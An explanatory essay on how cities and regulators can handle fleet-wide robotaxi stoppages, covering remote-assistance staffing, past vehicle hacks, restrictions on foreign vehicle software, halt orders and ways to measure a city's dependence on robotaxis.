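A fault that lasted one evening led to a four-month suspension. Wuhan could manage without its robotaxis because it still had buses, a metro and taxis with drivers. These events show how stalled robotaxis affect traffic and emergency crews, but not what happens to a city that has come to rely on them.

### Four kinds of remote support

In October 2026, the UK presented UN regulators with a paper that sorts remote support into four kinds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They differ in how well they work when many cars need help at once:

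| Kind | What people outside the vehicle do | When hundreds of cars need it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disable automated driving until someone lifts the order | Works for any number of cars, but may leave them in the road |
| Remote fleet management | Observe the fleet without driving | Staff can see the problem early and send cars elsewhere |
| Remote assistance | Give information while the system keeps driving | Cars wait in a queue for answers |
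| Remote driving | Drive the vehicle from a distance | Each moving car needs its own driver and a good connection |

San Francisco's problem was mostly with remote assistance. The number of assistants a fleet needs is roughly

A = N × r × t

where N is the number of cars, r is the number of requests each makes per hour, and t is the time in hours that an assistant needs for each answer. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours and an answer takes one minute. Three or four assistants can handle this, and a company with 20 seems well prepared. If a blackout makes each car ask six times an hour, the fleet needs 80 assistants. With only 20, hundreds of cars would be waiting in the road within ten minutes.

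SFCTA reports that Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Shanghai sets a required ratio in public rules. A company testing driverless vehicles there needs one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with permission, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The company must also send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. At one officer for every three cars, the imagined fleet of 800 would have 267 people on duty, easily enough for the blackout. But most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day, which makes it hard to stay alert.

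It is cheaper to have cars ask assistants for confirmation less often. In January 2026, Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet so that cars would know about region-wide power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. A car that knows the power is out can expect dark signals and ask for help less often. But these requests are also a safeguard, and cars that make fewer of them may enter some crossings where an assistant would have told them to wait.

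Adding staff doesn't help cars that have lost their connection. The UK paper suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. China has gone further, with a June 2026 draft of its mandatory safety standard that required the system to handle an unstable connection or failed remote assistance on its own, according to 凤凰网. The final text also covers remote assistance, TechNode reports. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

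### Deliberate interference

Someone could also cause a stoppage on purpose. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of some functions of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Its manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers have since found weaknesses in other carmakers' online services, and the companies have usually fixed them before the details became public.

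An attacker can cause trouble without controlling the steering. In 2010, more than 100 people in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. The dealership that sold the cars had fitted them with devices for disabling the cars of customers who fell behind on payments, and police accused a former employee of the attack. In 2022, attackers sent dozens of taxis with human drivers to the same address in Moscow, which caused a traffic jam. In 2025, a prankster in San Francisco did something similar without hacking, by getting about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street.

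The attackers in Austin and Moscow misused ordinary functions for disabling or dispatching cars. A robotaxi company needs such functions, including remote termination, but it can limit the damage from misuse. It can divide the fleet into groups with separate credentials, so that one stolen password is not enough to stop every car, and require two people to approve any order to the whole fleet. It could also program cars that are told to stop in a fast lane to drive to a safer place first.

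UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a management system for cyber security, much as other rules require one for safety. The German Ethics Commission's Rule 14, on attacks that could destroy public confidence, sets a useful standard because it covers the worst case as well as the average. But confidence also depends on what people know, so a company that conceals an attack could appear to meet the standard better than one that reports it. Regulators would need compulsory reports of serious attacks and figures on how many cars an intruder could have reached.

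Some Wuhan residents ordered rides again as soon as they could after the failure, which suggests that people can be fairly forgiving when nobody gets hurt. An attack that made 100 cars crash at once would test that forgiveness much more.

### Restrictions on foreign vehicle software

Governments also worry about companies that are authorized to send updates. A supplier could pass inspection today and send a harmful update next year because its own government ordered it to. Inspecting one version of the software offers little protection against this, because the supplier can later replace that version.

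In January 2025, the US Commerce Department banned the import and sale of passenger vehicles containing certain connectivity or automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell connected cars with these systems in the United States even if they build them there. The department argued that foreign governments could use the cars to collect sensitive data or interfere with vehicles on American roads.

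Critics call the rule protectionist. Very few Chinese cars were on American roads, and the United States had already raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024. An ownership test also excludes a careful Chinese supplier while admitting a careless American one. But the rule can protect American carmakers and still address a real weakness. A narrower rule might address the same weakness. Waymo's newest robotaxi, for example, uses a vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, but Waymo says the vehicles arrive without Zeekr's connectivity equipment and that it installs its own driving system in the United States.

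In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and found that the manufacturer could access it remotely for updates and diagnostics. In theory, the manufacturer could have used this access to stop the bus. Ruter found no evidence of misuse, but it responded with stricter purchasing requirements and work on firewalls that would give it local control.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity risk. It would cover 18 critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. China objected that the plan was protectionist. In February, Poland's army barred Chinese-made cars from its sites. The Chinese company Baidu started tests with PostBus in Switzerland in June and with Uber and Freenow in London in July, according to FintecDaily. The proposed law would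 not cover these services because Switzerland and the UK are not in the EU.

China's own rules reflect the same fear. Since 2021, companies have had to store important vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Two mandatory standards on the security of location and mapping data will apply from October 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The concern is reasonable, because a fleet with cameras can map military sites and record who visits them. But foreign companies also need Chinese partners with mapping licences, which favours domestic businesses.

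Such rules can split the fleet learning loop. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send its training videos abroad, and that the United States would not let it train its AI in China. Under such limits, driving data from China can do very little to improve the software in the rest of the fleet. But if each country has its own version of the software, a bad update is less likely to reach every country.

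A rule is easier to defend against accusations of protectionism if it applies to all suppliers, including domestic ones. Governments could require that a local organisation have final control over every fleet's updates, and that every fleet be able to keep operating safely after disconnecting from the manufacturer. Banning a foreign supplier would still be reasonable where nobody could check that its fleets met these requirements, or where the country might soon be at war with the supplier's country.

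### What the remedies would have changed

Staged releases are the standard protection against a bad update. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them. If it had updated 1% of the computers first and waited to see whether they crashed, most of the others would probably have been unaffected. But there is no evidence that a new version of the driving software caused the stoppages in San Francisco or Wuhan, so staged releases probably wouldn't have prevented them. Staged releases also miss faults that appear only in rare conditions. A version that can't handle a blackout may run in a few cars for weeks without any sign of trouble.

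A better safe stop would have made more difference in Wuhan. A car that loses its connection in a fast lane should be able to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit on its own. To do this, it needs maps and enough computing power on board, and some roads have no safe place to stop. In San Francisco, the cars needed to be able to drive through dark signals without waiting for an answer. Regulators should therefore test where a car stops and whether it can clear the road, as well as whether it stops without hitting anything.

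Giving emergency crews direct access to the cars would have shortened some of the delays. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and finally move it themselves if the company releases control. When hundreds of cars need attention, waiting for the company is the step most likely to hold crews up. A physical key or an electronic credential would let them move a car without calling anyone. Thieves would want the same credential, so the car could limit anyone using it to walking speed and a short distance.

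Fleet caps reduce the number of blocked streets, but each car may wait just as long for help, since a company with half as many cars might also employ half as many assistants. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, wants California to cap self-driving cars at 5% of its rideshare vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That would leave plenty of human drivers to take over if robotaxis stopped. But Castellanos has an obvious interest in the proposal, and 5% is hard to justify on the evidence so far. SFMTA instead asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Regulators could combine the two ideas by raising a company's cap each time it shows that it can handle a larger emergency.

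Using several suppliers helps keep some cars running when the fault is in one company's software or servers. Suppose four companies each run 250 cars, and each company's whole fleet has a 0.1% chance of stopping on any given day. One of the fleets would stop about every 250 days on average, but the other 750 cars would normally keep running. If the faults are independent, all four fleets would almost never stop together.

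Fleets run by different companies are unlikely to be fully independent. Four companies may use the same mobile network or cloud provider, and a blackout turns off the traffic lights for all of them. Musk said the San Francisco power cut did not affect Tesla's service, but its cars there had human drivers. A ban on foreign suppliers protects against one kind of fleet-wide failure, but it can make another more likely by leaving a city with fewer companies to choose from.

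### The power to halt a fleet

Public authorities can already stop fleets by withdrawing permission, as California did with Cruise in 2023. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a draft of China's new road traffic law would let authorities order manufacturers to suspend automated driving systems that endanger traffic. Shanghai's rules require immediate suspension after certain serious crashes. These powers make sense when continuing to drive is more dangerous than stopping.

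In a blackout, ordering a whole fleet to stop at once could do more harm than the original fault. San Francisco needed cars to leave particular streets. The city sent "avoid the area" messages when a fire broke out at 5:32 p.m., but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, trying to get one car moved. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of such a message. In the first hour of an emergency, that power is more useful than a fleet-wide stop, provided the cars can still receive the company's instructions.

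A halt order should therefore specify what cars should do next, such as finish their trips if they can, keep named streets clear and park in agreed places. Waymo eventually did something similar, according to Smart Cities Dive. It told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. Authorities should send such orders through the company, with a backup for when the company doesn't respond. A single government switch for every fleet would be a tempting target for attackers and would expose all fleets to a shared fault, the kind of problem it was meant to control.

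The power to suspend a fleet also becomes harder to use as a city grows more dependent on that fleet. A regulator can readily suspend a fleet that carries 2% of passengers. Suspending one that carries 60% could keep nurses from reaching hospitals, so the regulator might tolerate a dangerous fault for longer.

### Evidence that dependence is tolerable

A city can estimate how many trips would become impossible if its robotaxis stopped:

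u = s − c − d

Here s is the share of trips that robotaxis carry, c is the share that other transport could take on at short notice, and d is the share that people could safely postpone. Suppose c is 8% and d is 10%. If robotaxis carry 5% of trips, the city can cope easily. If they carry 60%, then 42% of all trips become impossible. As robotaxis replace buses and taxis, c probably shrinks too, so the city has to remeasure it regularly. It also has to count ambulance journeys, wheelchair users and night workers separately, because people with no other way to travel can be overlooked in an average.

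A good record doesn't show that fleet-wide failures are rare enough. To be 95% confident that they happen less than once in 50 years, a city would need about 150 years without one. Twenty cities could collect that much experience in seven and a half years, but only if their fleets failed independently. If all 20 fleets use the same software and the same cloud servers, they provide much less evidence than 20 independent fleets would.

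Cities therefore need to practice for fleet failures. They could cut the connection to ten parked cars, then to ten cars in quiet traffic, and eventually to a whole district's fleet during the day, with crews ready to step in. They would measure how many cars cleared the lanes on their own, how long crews took to move the others, and how quickly the company answered its hotline. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. SFMTA wants tabletop and on-road exercises, and wants companies to disclose where their cars stop and for how long.

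The most demanding exercise would be a planned day without robotaxis. If people still got to work, hospitals remained staffed and emergency calls took no longer than usual, the city would have direct evidence that it could manage a short stoppage. It would also need a plan for a stoppage as long as Wuhan's, which lasted four months, including enough drivers with recent practice to replace the robotaxis.
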